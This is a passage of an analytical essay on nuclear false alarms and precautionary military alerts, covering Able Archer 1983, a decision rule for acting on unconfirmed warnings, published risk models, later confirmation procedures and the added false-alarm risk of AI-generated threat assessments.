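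This account is one man's memory, published two decades later, but it is consistent with Moscow dropping the idea of sending troops. The two navies showed less restraint. American and Soviet warships were following each other around the Mediterranean, the Soviet squadron grew to more than ninety vessels, and the US Sixth Fleet stayed at raised readiness into November, according to Disaster-Wise. A captain with an enemy ship a few miles away had much less time than the Politburo, which had hours to discuss what the alert meant, and he could not safely treat the ship as a diplomatic signal.

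### The Soviet air alert of November 1983

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise in which NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Headquarters exchanged messages, and few troops moved. The 1983 exercise used new procedures and message formats and, for the first time, simulated moving from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence had spent more than two years looking for signs of a surprise attack.

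The best account of the Soviet alert is *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots 1989), a memo by Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. He wrote it shortly before retiring, and it cites reports by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. On the evening of 2 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert and staffed their command posts around the clock. Each regiment received orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes against "first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were involved.

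One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested they were arming for war. The inference is ingenious but weak, because a unit can also get its weight calculations wrong in training.

Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, ordered the whole Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland to go on alert. According to the intercept report, this included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, adds that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet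 air units also flew only intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

It is less certain that the exercise itself triggered the alert. Perroots says Able Archer started on 3 November, and the intercept report dated the Soviet response to it from 2 to 11 November, but the advisory board says the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites a US Air Force after-action report to dispute the earlier dates. If the board is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise. Perroots may have counted the preliminary messages as part of the exercise. Either way, Soviet units raised their readiness before NATO had rehearsed any nuclear strike, so they were responding to an exercise they expected or to its early stages.

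### Perroots's decision

Perroots read the first report on the morning of 5 November, two and a half days after the Soviet order. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter, who had the authority to raise the readiness of real forces, asked whether he should. Perroots advised him to watch the situation carefully but said there was too little evidence to justify an alert.

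At that moment American air bases in Europe, including Minter's own at Ramstein, were practicing getting combat aircraft ready. If Minter had ordered real preparations, Soviet observers would have had to distinguish them from the practice. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on raised alert levels at American bases. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later reported that analysts in Moscow had predicted the West would attack from the alert stage called State Orange. NATO's forces were at State Orange in the exercise when Minter asked his question.

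Perroots did not know most of this. The report on Poland, from a more sensitive source, arrived only in December, and Gordievsky's information reached him in 1985. He admitted he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given in November if he had known what he learned later. More accurate intelligence about Soviet forces might therefore have led to the more dangerous decision, because it would have made the Soviet preparations look worse without explaining the fear behind them.

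Two CIA officials made a similar point in *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*. They called it a paradox that Perroots thought he had made the right judgment "for the wrong reasons". They also took seriously his worry that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". But they noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture, and thought his memo changed none of the CIA's broader conclusions about the period.

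The American warning system performed badly. Perroots wrote that it did not register the alert until about 9 November, when a photograph showed fully armed fighters at an East German base. By then Soviet aircraft had been grounded for almost a week. Analysts could attribute the lack of flights to the weekend and then to the Soviet holiday on 7 November. The CIA reply implies that the system had already shown the alert when Perroots gave his advice, but he was there, and his account is more detailed. If American intelligence could almost miss an alert of this size in the most closely watched part of Europe, it could also have missed smaller Soviet reactions to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

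### How close was war?

The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". Some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike, but there was no sign of the large mobilization that American analysts expected before a Soviet attack. The board praised the American officers for doing nothing, but noted that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The National Security Archive quotes the board as calling Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

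Several historians think this greatly exaggerates the importance of the episode. Simon Miles makes the fullest case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. A member of the Soviet General Staff recalled that his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but when it met on 15 November, it discussed domestic matters.

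Miles also points to September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported American missile launches and the General Staff readily accepted the duty officer's judgment that the alarm was false. Some Soviet missile bases did raise their alert level in November, but their officers learned that this was because of the holiday on 7 November.

This is strong evidence that the Soviet leadership was not about to start a war, but it is weaker evidence about the air units. Miles accepts that they took "certain steps", and explains these partly as a reminder to Washington that the Soviet Union was ready to respond. But the advisory board found that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps in secret, to keep American intelligence from detecting them, so those steps could not have served as a reminder. The secrecy fits better with the board's suggestion that the commanders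 may have wanted a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. No Soviet strike came, but the board could not rule out that they were preparing to strike first.

Miles's argument from timing also has a problem. He argues that frightened commanders would not have ended the Soviet alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise from 7 to 11 November, and the board says the halt in flights lasted until 10 November. The alert's end date is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Soviet planners also expected NATO to use an exercise to launch an attack before it reached full readiness, so the last days of the exercise were not necessarily the most frightening to them.

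Soviet sources also disagree with one another. The National Security Archive quotes a Soviet missile officer who remembered that his unit and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff constantly followed the exercise. According to the Archive's 2025 collection, a February 1984 article in a Soviet military journal described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to distinguish from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression". The article may have been partly propaganda, but the journal was confidential and meant for Soviet officers, so the article was probably not intended to frighten the West.

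In a 2021 reply on the History News Network to the release of Perroots's memo, Miles objected that believers in a near miss had seized on one passage in a much larger set of documents. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a counter-alert can occur without anyone in power expecting war. In 1973 the Politburo discussed the American alert and did not respond. In 1983 the head of the air forces ordered the alert in Poland, and there is no evidence that the Politburo discussed it. Minter could have responded without asking the president. The exchange of alerts that Bracken feared seems more likely among commanders who can raise readiness on their own authority than among political leaders, who have more to lose and usually more time.

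### The limits of the record

These cases cannot give a reliable rate of counter-alerts, because there are fewer than a dozen and they differ in almost everything that should matter, including how long the alert lasted, whether the other side noticed it and how quickly its forces could respond. October 1962 is the only case in which both superpowers were at raised nuclear readiness in an open confrontation, and many Soviet weapons then took much longer to prepare than later ones did. In 1983, Soviet units went on alert but American forces did not raise their own alert in response, so nobody knows whether the Soviet units would have gone further if they had, or recognized the American alert as a precaution.

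The outcome is also hard to interpret, a problem Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls" (quoted in a Hudson Institute paper). A false alarm that officers catch in time can show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. The absence of a nuclear war does not settle the matter, because if one of these episodes had ended in war, there might be no archives and few historians to study it.

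The surviving files are also incomplete. The National Security Archive found that the US Air Force has classified the fact that American forces went to DEFCON 3 in 1973, although the alert was in the news the next morning. In 2025 the State Department republished its official history of US–Soviet relations in 1983 without 15 pages on Able Archer that contained Perroots's memo and the CIA's reply to it.

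## When is a precaution worth its risk, and which procedures lower it?

There are too few counter-alerts on record to calculate how dangerous the next precaution would be. A simple rule can still show which quantities matter and roughly how large the risk must be before a precaution is not worth taking.

### A rule for acting on a warning

A precautionary alert action has an ordinary cost *c*, mostly fuel, wear and the chance of an accident, whether or not the warning is real. Let *p* be the chance that it is real. In that case the action saves something worth *V*, such as bombers that the attack would have caught on the runway. If the warning is false, there is a chance *q* that an adversary sees the action and reacts dangerously, at a loss of *E*. (The reaction counts only when the warning is false, because a real attacker has already launched.) Acting is better than doing nothing when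 the expected saving is larger than the expected cost:

*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*qE*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *qE*) / (*V* + *qE*)

The table uses illustrative numbers. *V* is 100 and *c* is 0.01, so the burden of the precaution is a ten-thousandth of the loss it might prevent. *E* is 1,000, so a dangerous reaction is ten times as bad as losing the bombers.

| Chance of a dangerous reaction (*q*) | *qE* | Act if the chance of a real attack is above |
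|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | about 1 in 6 |

If one alert in a thousand provokes a reaction, the threshold rises a hundredfold. SAC's instruction to alert the bombers on any indication of attack makes sense if *q* is zero. Hart and Goldwater, in effect, also assumed that *q* was zero when they defended the engine start.

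The bottom row may be closer to conditions in a crisis. A warning is more likely to be real in a crisis, but the threshold can rise faster than *p* does. A 5 percent chance that the warning is real is ample reason to start engines when *q* is 1 in 1,000, but far from enough when *q* is 1 in 50.

Of the five quantities, the Air Force can measure only *c* at all well. Planners can estimate how many bombers a few minutes' warning would save, but *V* also depends on what a surviving bomber is worth after a nuclear attack, which is a matter of judgment.

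The available evidence about *p* comes entirely from false warnings. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences on possible threats each year from 1977 to 1983. The seven yearly figures add up to 999 conferences, none of which took place during an attack. This puts the chance that such a conference concerns a real attack below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That upper bound is below the threshold of 1 in 100 but thirty times the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so we cannot tell from this record whether SAC's old instruction was sensible, even assuming nobody was watching. The record also combines warnings of very different quality, nearly all from quiet times.

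Nobody can measure *q* or *E*. The rule uses only their product, so an analyst who makes *E* ten times larger and *q* ten times smaller gets the same answer, and nothing that happened in 1979 or 1980 could show which pair of estimates was right. A very small chance of nuclear war can easily outweigh a large chance of a harmless counter-alert.

One objection to judging each warning separately, as the rule does, is that an adversary can plan around a habit of waiting. If Soviet planners had known that SAC would always wait five minutes, they could have looked for a way to destroy its bombers in four. But destroying the bombers would have gained them little while the United States could still retaliate with submarines and land-based missiles. The objection would be much more serious for a country that kept all its nuclear weapons at a few airfields.

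### Acting now or in three minutes

An officer who receives a warning can usually act immediately, or check it first and act slightly later. Suppose that waiting for confirmation loses a fraction *f* of what the precaution would save in a real attack, and that the check reliably exposes a false warning. Waiting then increases the expected loss from a real attack by *pfV* and reduces the expected loss from a false warning by (1 − *p*)(*c* + *qE*).

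If a warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real and waiting would lose half the bombers, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 when *V* is 100. Acting immediately on a false warning leads to a loss of about 0.01 if no adversary can react, so the officer should act. If *qE* is 1, the expected loss from acting immediately is about 1, twenty times the expected loss from waiting. The two choices are equal when *qE* is about 0.04.

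If the display shows land-based missiles that are still 15 minutes away, taking three minutes to check the warning loses almost none of the bombers. *f* is then close to zero, and the officer should wait whatever the values of *q* and *E*, because acting immediately would add some risk and save almost no bombers. This is why the engine start of 6 June 1980 is much harder to defend than the one on 3 June.

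Some checks, such as looking at the sensor displays, take only seconds. Suppose again that a warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and that the satellites and radars would all miss a real attack one time in a hundred. If the displays show nothing, the chance that the warning is real falls to about 1 in 100,000. That is below every threshold in the table, including the one calculated without considering the adversary.

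### Estimates of the risk

Two groups of researchers have tried to quantify the danger of false alarms, although both studied missile launches, not precautions. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the steps from a first alarm to a decision to retaliate. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, which means firing on early sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has landed. They thought both superpowers expected to be forced into this policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

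That figure depends heavily on how many minutes leaders have. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time for officers to resolve an alarm, and takes many of its inputs from Wallace and colleagues. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, as both Barrett's model and the table below assume, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). The table applies this formula to a 30-day crisis with about 12 alarms, based on 149 alarms a year, the middle figure for 1977 to 1983.

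| Time before leaders must decide | Chance that one alarm is still open | Chance of at least one such alarm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20.25 minutes (land-based missiles) | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 51% |
| 3.25 minutes (submarine missiles) | 40% | 99% |

The longest and shortest times are the supplement's best guesses for the United States under launch on warning. The middle row comes close to the 1986 result, but this is a reconstruction with borrowed inputs, not the original calculation. Changing one assumption by a few minutes can turn an even chance into a near certainty or a small risk.

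It is also unclear when an alarm counts as resolved. On 3 June 1980 officers disbelieved the display within minutes, but NORAD's formal "no" came at minute 29. Leaders would have had time to spare if the officers' disbelief resolved the alarm, but they would have run out of time in every row of the table if only the formal "no" did. Even an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack might not trigger one, because a president could choose to wait for the missiles to land.

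Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false alarm. They built a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the events that must combine to cause it. In their main branch, a false alarm leads to a Threat Assessment Conference, officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader decides to launch. They multiplied the probabilities of these steps together. A second branch covers lesser alarms that stay unresolved too long during a crisis, and a third covers nuclear terrorism that resembles a missile attack.

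They assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. Since most inputs were uncertain, they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. For example, the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis ranged from 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent the most likely.

The estimated chance of inadvertent nuclear war averaged 2 percent per year, with a median of 0.9 percent. Nine tenths of the estimates fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in quiet times, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. Terrorism contributed little to the estimated risk.

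With the model's inputs, the two countries would spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours would account for about half of the total risk. An hour of crisis would then be several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. This is partly because the researchers assumed lower standards of evidence and a greater willingness to launch during a crisis. A later RAND paper also describes the higher risk in a crisis as a common assumption.

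The least reliable input is the chance that a leader who receives a serious false alarm decides to launch. For quiet times, Barrett and colleagues derived it from a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Yeltsin did not launch. Their formula starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so one case without a launch gives an average launch probability of one third. Podvig doubts that the alarm ever reached Yeltsin. If he is right, the incident was less dangerous than it seemed, yet removing it would raise the average to one half. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows about what a leader would do.

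Halving the number of false alarms in the model does not halve the risk, because a shorter record of harmless alarms raises the estimated chance that officers would promote the next one. The alarm data were also thirty years old by 2013, since NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The researchers treated Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. But in Podvig's account of Soviet plans, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions, which suggests a much lower risk on that side.

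Barrett and colleagues acknowledged most of this and advised readers to give more weight to the ranges than to any one number. They checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when no such war occurred. That rules out an average yearly risk above about 8 percent, but it is a weak test, because a true risk of 2 percent a year would still have left a 47 percent chance of no war in all 37 years. They also compared their median with an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman of about 1 percent a year. Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war between the two countries, not just false alarms, so the agreement supports their estimate less than it seems to.

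Neither group estimated *q*. Wallace and colleagues started with a crisis already under way. Barrett and colleagues treated the chance of a crisis as an input to their model, so a bomber alert in it cannot start a crisis or make one worse. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later widened the scope to 14 scenarios, including inadvertent escalation, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, and remarked that the probability of nuclear war had received little scholarly attention. Their list covers the danger of precautions, but they did not measure it.

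The models are more useful for comparing remedies, since errors in the inputs partly cancel. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast gives officers more time to check a warning. Barrett and colleagues found that this would cut the median yearly risk from 0.9 percent to 0.5 percent if one country did it and to 0.3 percent if both did. The median would also fall to 0.5 percent if each country secretly kept its forces at lower readiness half the time.

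### Confirming before forces move

The Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the American rules within a week of the second June alarm. According to an official history published by the National Security Archive, their orders of 12 and 27 June 1980 barred commanders from raising readiness or moving forces on computer-generated threat data unless direct data from the sensors confirmed the threat. Hart and Goldwater report that Strategic Air Command also changed its standing instruction, requiring its duty officer to compare data straight from the sensors with NORAD's data "under most conditions" before alerting the bombers and tankers. They called this an interim change and did not list the exceptions.

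These orders would have prevented most of the alerts. In three of the four alarms during which aircraft moved or started engines, the false attack existed only in NORAD's computers or its messages, and the sensors showed nothing. The orders would not have stopped the fourth alarm, in March 1980, because it began with a real launch that the sensors detected. They also would not help if a satellite mistook something else for a missile.

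On 13 June, a day after the first order, Brown told Carter that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning indication, which is hard to reconcile with the orders. Perhaps he meant an indication from a sensor, or his staff had written the passage before the orders went out. He and the Joint Chiefs may also have disagreed, and the second order may have been needed because the first had left some doubt. In terms of the rule, Brown was thinking of a large *V* and a small *c*. The Joint Chiefs' orders allowed a much better estimate of *p* after a small delay, probably of seconds, since the sensor data were already on display.

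The delay would be more dangerous if an enemy had blinded the sensors first, as SAC feared when its lines went dead in November 1961. Officers could guard against this by checking that the satellites and radars were working, as they did in November 1979, before treating an empty display as evidence that no attack was under way. But a rule that moved bombers whenever a sensor failed would again cause alerts when there was no attack, since equipment fails far more often than enemies attack.

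In a crisis, the standard for confirmation was lower. According to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command systems quoted in Barrett and colleagues' supplement, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Tension is a legitimate reason to think an attack more likely, but it doesn't confirm a sensor's warning, because it would be present whether or not the sensor had made a mistake. The need for confirmation was therefore a weaker safeguard in a crisis, when a precaution was most likely to provoke a reaction.

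Several changes shortened the time it took to expose a fault. The Department of Defense memo to Carter reports that voice circuits now linked all the command posts continuously, so officers could identify a false display by asking each other. On 6 June it had taken two minutes just to open a conference. NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which lacked some displays for assessing a large attack in detail. After the switch, all the command posts would receive the same information. This was a small drawback, because disagreement between the screens had been one of the clues that the June warnings were false.

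NORAD had constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, so a single bad circuit could produce a false attack report by changing a few digits. Hart and Goldwater describe a new format that carried no missile counts and a new display that let NORAD see what it was sending. Before that, NORAD's officers depended on the other command posts to report what their screens showed.

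An off-site facility for testing software, partly in service from September 1980, removed the need to run simulated attacks on the live system. On training, the senators only asked whether controllers were learning to balance their checklists against their own judgment.

After November 1979, Brown promised a review of the launch rules for fighters and command aircraft, in the memo that Odom forwarded. The Pacific Command's aircraft still took off on 3 June. The Joint Chiefs' orders dealt with this problem better because they covered any movement of forces based on unconfirmed data.

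Hart and Goldwater also wanted to separate the people who judged whether an attack was under way from those who commanded the response. Few people had studied the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. Separation seems sensible because SAC had reason to set its threshold too low. It would lose its bombers if it waited too long, and would suffer little of the harm from alarming Moscow. But separation adds at least a telephone call, and it achieves little if the command that responds is free to act whatever the answer. In the senators' account of 3 June, SAC telephoned NORAD, heard that NORAD had no indication of a launch, and ordered the engine start anyway.

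On 15 July the Joint Chiefs asked for warning information "of unquestioned validity", which no warning system can provide. Five years later, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress that false events had continued even though NORAD had spent more than $16 million fixing the faults of 1979 and 1980. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) also reported that the computers at NORAD and the other three command posts processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences. This is a problem for a rule that requires a controller to compare two displays, because the displays may disagree even when there is no sensor fault or attack.

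Bowsher said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions," whereas Hart and Goldwater had insisted that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. The senators are more convincing about nuclear war, since no one took a step toward a launch. Bowsher's phrase fits the alerts quite well, but it understates what happened, because forces did react prematurely in some cases.

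Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Confirming a warning first helps, because crews who run to their aircraft only when a sensor has detected something have more reason to believe the order. Fewer false alarms also make each remaining alarm more credible. That is good if the next warning is real, but it could make an unusual false warning more dangerous than a familiar one.

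### Quieter, shorter and announced precautions

Confirmation mainly improves the estimate of *p*. Commanders can also reduce *q* by choosing steps that an adversary is less likely to see or misread. For example, crews could sit in their aircraft with the engines off, as they did for most of both June alerts. This is quieter than running the engines and saves the time it takes to reach the aircraft, but crews would still have to start the engines if the warning proved true. That delay might have mattered on 3 June, when the display showed submarine-launched missiles, but it would not have mattered on 6 June.

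Hiding an alert is risky because an adversary who discovers it may take the concealment as evidence of an attack. American analysts found the Soviet air units of 1983 more alarming once they learned how much the commanders had tried to hide. A hidden precaution also loses any deterrent effect a visible one would have. Quiet precautions therefore work best when they are ordinary enough not to need hiding.

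A time limit, after which an alert ends unless someone renews it, lowers the risk by giving an adversary less time to notice and respond. If SAC had released its crews on 6 June when the conference closed at minute 4, the alert would have been less than a quarter as long. The flight time of the reported missiles is a natural limit. If a reported submarine missile has not landed after twenty minutes, it probably never existed. The alarm of October 1979 ended this way. However, a real attack could follow the false warning, and new false numbers can restart the time limit, as they might have on 6 June. An enemy who knew the limit could also time an attack for just after it, but would have to know that a false alarm had occurred.

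Canceling the order is not enough to end a precaution. According to the official history, the Pacific Command canceled the emergency launch of its command aircraft on 3 June, but the crew kept flying to complete several hours of routine airborne alert. This may have been the less alarming choice, since the aircraft flew such missions anyway. But a foreign observer who had seen the hurried takeoff would have had no sign that the emergency was over.

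Telling the adversary about an alert is the most direct way to lower the chance of a dangerous misreading. Wallace and colleagues urged the superpowers to improve their communication in a crisis, and the two governments already had a hotline and a protocol for nuclear incidents. But an officer who takes the warning seriously would be telephoning the suspected attacker, and the call could reveal that the bombers were still on the ground. Explaining the alert is much easier once the warning has been judged false and the alert is winding down. An explanation at that point would also help if the adversary notices the alert late and responds after it has ended, which is the worst timing.

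The United States did the opposite in 1980. Brown told Carter that repeated incidents could weaken Soviet perceptions of the American system, and that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with little publicity. He may have been right that publicity would embarrass the United States, but it would also have given Soviet officers an innocent explanation for the next American alert, and the repairs were good news for Moscow. Private notice through the hotline could have provided most of that benefit without newspaper coverage.

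Notice also has to reach the person watching the screen, which the Norwegian warning in 1995 apparently never did. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes a later case in which missile launches in a Russian exercise set off an incoming-missile alarm at the American air base at Ramstein in Germany. The base canceled the alarm when it became clear that the launches were part of a planned exercise.

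Checking the sensors first is the best single procedure, because it takes only seconds, requires nothing from the adversary, and would have prevented three of the four alerts. Time limits are the next best, because they would have shortened all four with little downside. Talking to the adversary might matter more than either in a crisis, but it depends on trust, which a crisis tends to destroy.

### Bombers and command aircraft since 1991

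American bombers no longer start their engines on a false warning, because none wait on the runway with nuclear weapons aboard. President George H. W. Bush took them off ground alert in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026) reports that they still do not carry nuclear weapons day to day, and lists 46 B-52s and 20 B-2s that can. This entire nuclear-capable fleet is about two thirds the size of the force on alert in 1980.

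This removed the precaution of starting bombers' engines on a warning, but it made readying bombers in a crisis more conspicuous. Crews would first have to load the weapons, which would take far longer than starting engines and be much more visible to foreign intelligence. Keeping bombers on permanent ground alert would avoid that rush and make a crisis somewhat quieter. But the bombers would again depend on the warning system, and each false warning would again raise the question of whether to start the engines, which would add some danger outside a crisis.

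In 2023 a congressional commission on strategic posture recommended that the Air Force prepare for some future bombers to "be on continuous alert status." The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2024) describes the proposal as continuous patrols by the B-21, a stealth bomber still in development. Patrols would bring back the expense and accidents that helped end the flights of the 1960s. Continuous alert could also mean keeping bombers ready on the ground, a quite different policy that would bring back the problem of June 1980.

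Air Force officials have said that a return to alert could strain manpower and infrastructure, and the bombers are old. Davis, testifying for the Air Force's Global Strike Command in 2026, said the B-52 had been in service for 64 years and the B-2 for 32. In September the Air Force began a campaign to get more B-52s and B-1s fit to fly by speeding up maintenance and the supply of spare parts (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). A bomber on alert is also unavailable for other missions, so *c* is probably a larger share of the calculation now than in 1980.

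The deterrent benefit is uncertain too. The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert* quotes General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, as saying the benefit would depend on the adversary and "whether they're paying attention to our readiness status." An adversary that watches closely enough to be deterred by an alert will also notice one that begins by mistake.

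The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has made the question more pressing. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that Global Strike Command is prepared to restore nuclear capability to the 30 active B-52s that lost it under the treaty, if ordered to. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* describes the law that permits this. Restoring that capability would not put any bombers on alert, but it would increase the number of nuclear-capable bombers a president could put on alert.

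Command aircraft never fully left alert. SAC stopped keeping its airborne command post constantly in the air in July 1990, and the Navy's E-6B took over the command post's role in 1998. The Air Force still keeps at least one E-4B ready around the clock to carry the president or the secretary of defense, the same job that the aircraft at Andrews had in 1979. Crews of the 400 US land-based missiles have no precaution equivalent to starting an aircraft's engines, because the only way to get a missile out of the path of an attack is to launch it. The takeoff of a command aircraft is therefore the American precaution from 1979 and 1980 that could most easily happen again, and it is still one of the easiest to see.

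## What changes when the unconfirmed warning comes from an AI system?

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 all concerned missiles supposedly already in flight. An AI system can also warn of an attack that has not begun. It might forecast an adversary's mobilization, rank the possible reasons for a fleet leaving port, or summarize satellite images, intercepted messages and news reports in a page. Such a judgment is a provisional AI assessment until independent evidence confirms it.

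In June 1980, SAC's controller saw a missile count on a screen and had to decide whether to act on it. An officer today might instead read that a rival air force is probably preparing to attack, that the AI system is 70 percent confident, and that an exercise is the next most likely explanation. This warning is more informative than a missile count, but harder to check because radar can't detect intentions.

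### Tools for planning and warning

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a planning system called Thunderforge. Scale AI won a prototype contract, and the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific would get the software first (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine large language models with simulations and wargames, and that its uses would include "strategic assessment." A planner who asks such a system what Russia or China is likely to do next will get a provisional assessment from an AI.

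A newer project is closer to missile warning. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for bids, due by 24 September 2026, for software the Pentagon did not yet have. The software is meant to merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss, and display new data within five seconds. It should also produce alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects the project with the short timelines and unclear sensor data of missile defense.

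The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published the same month, argues more broadly that countries are already bringing AI into nuclear systems without the safeguards to manage it. The two American projects fit that description only loosely, since neither would control nuclear weapons. But a system that doesn't control weapons can still lead a commander to move them.

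### VanHerck's days of warning

General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, explained the appeal of such tools in July 2021, just after finishing the third Global Information Dominance Experiment. In it, all 11 US combatant commands shared sensor data and used AI to analyze it. The imagined opponent was an unnamed "peer competitor."

The software could learn, for example, how many cars were usually in a parking lot at a site that mattered to a rival. If the number changed enough, the software raised an alert, and a commander could point a satellite at the site. VanHerck said this gave him days of warning instead of minutes or hours, according to Military Online's transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). He could use that time to "potentially posture forces to create deterrence options."

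The plan included moving forces early. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) quotes VanHerck as wanting to shift homeland defense toward earlier "deter and deny" actions. According to Air University, participants in the last stage of the experiment tried a program called Matchmaker, which produced options for "machine-enabled crisis deterrence" using real-world forces. AI therefore helped both to detect a threat and to suggest the response.

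A reporter asked VanHerck whether this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with officers interpreting the data to fit what they already feared. He thought it was "exactly the opposite." He said people still made all the decisions, and late information pushed leaders toward escalation. If leaders knew sooner, he said, they could telephone the other government or position forces to deter it.

The parking-lot alert is sensibly designed, because the first response to it is to check again with a different sensor. VanHerck's reassurance about human decisions is less convincing, since people also decided to start the bombers' engines in June 1980. A telephone call is also a very different response from a movement of forces, because a call can include an explanation, while the adversary has to guess what a movement means.

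### More time, more warnings and larger moves

A commander with ten minutes' warning can start engines or get some aircraft off the ground, while one with two days can send ships to sea, spread squadrons over civilian airports and recall troops from leave. The slower steps protect more, but they are easier to see and last longer. SAC's alert on 3 June 1980 ended after 33 minutes, probably before Soviet intelligence could work out what was happening. A two-day dispersal would last almost 90 times as long, and commercial satellites could photograph it.

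Systems that examine more data may also raise more false alarms. VanHerck told reporters that older methods had left about 98 percent of the data from NORAD's northern radars unexamined, and that AI software now assessed all of it, which is about fifty times as much. If false indications increased in proportion, the error rate would have to fall by about 98 percent to keep their number the same. The increase would probably be smaller, because much of the unexamined data presumably contained nothing of interest.

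Forecasting has the same problem. Suppose a system watches 20 military sites and wrongly flags each one on 1 day in 100. It would produce 73 false alerts a year. If commanders moved forces in response to only one in ten, they would make about seven unnecessary moves a year. By comparison, US officers convened only two Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979. If each move had a 1 in 50 chance of provoking a dangerous reaction, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 13 percent.

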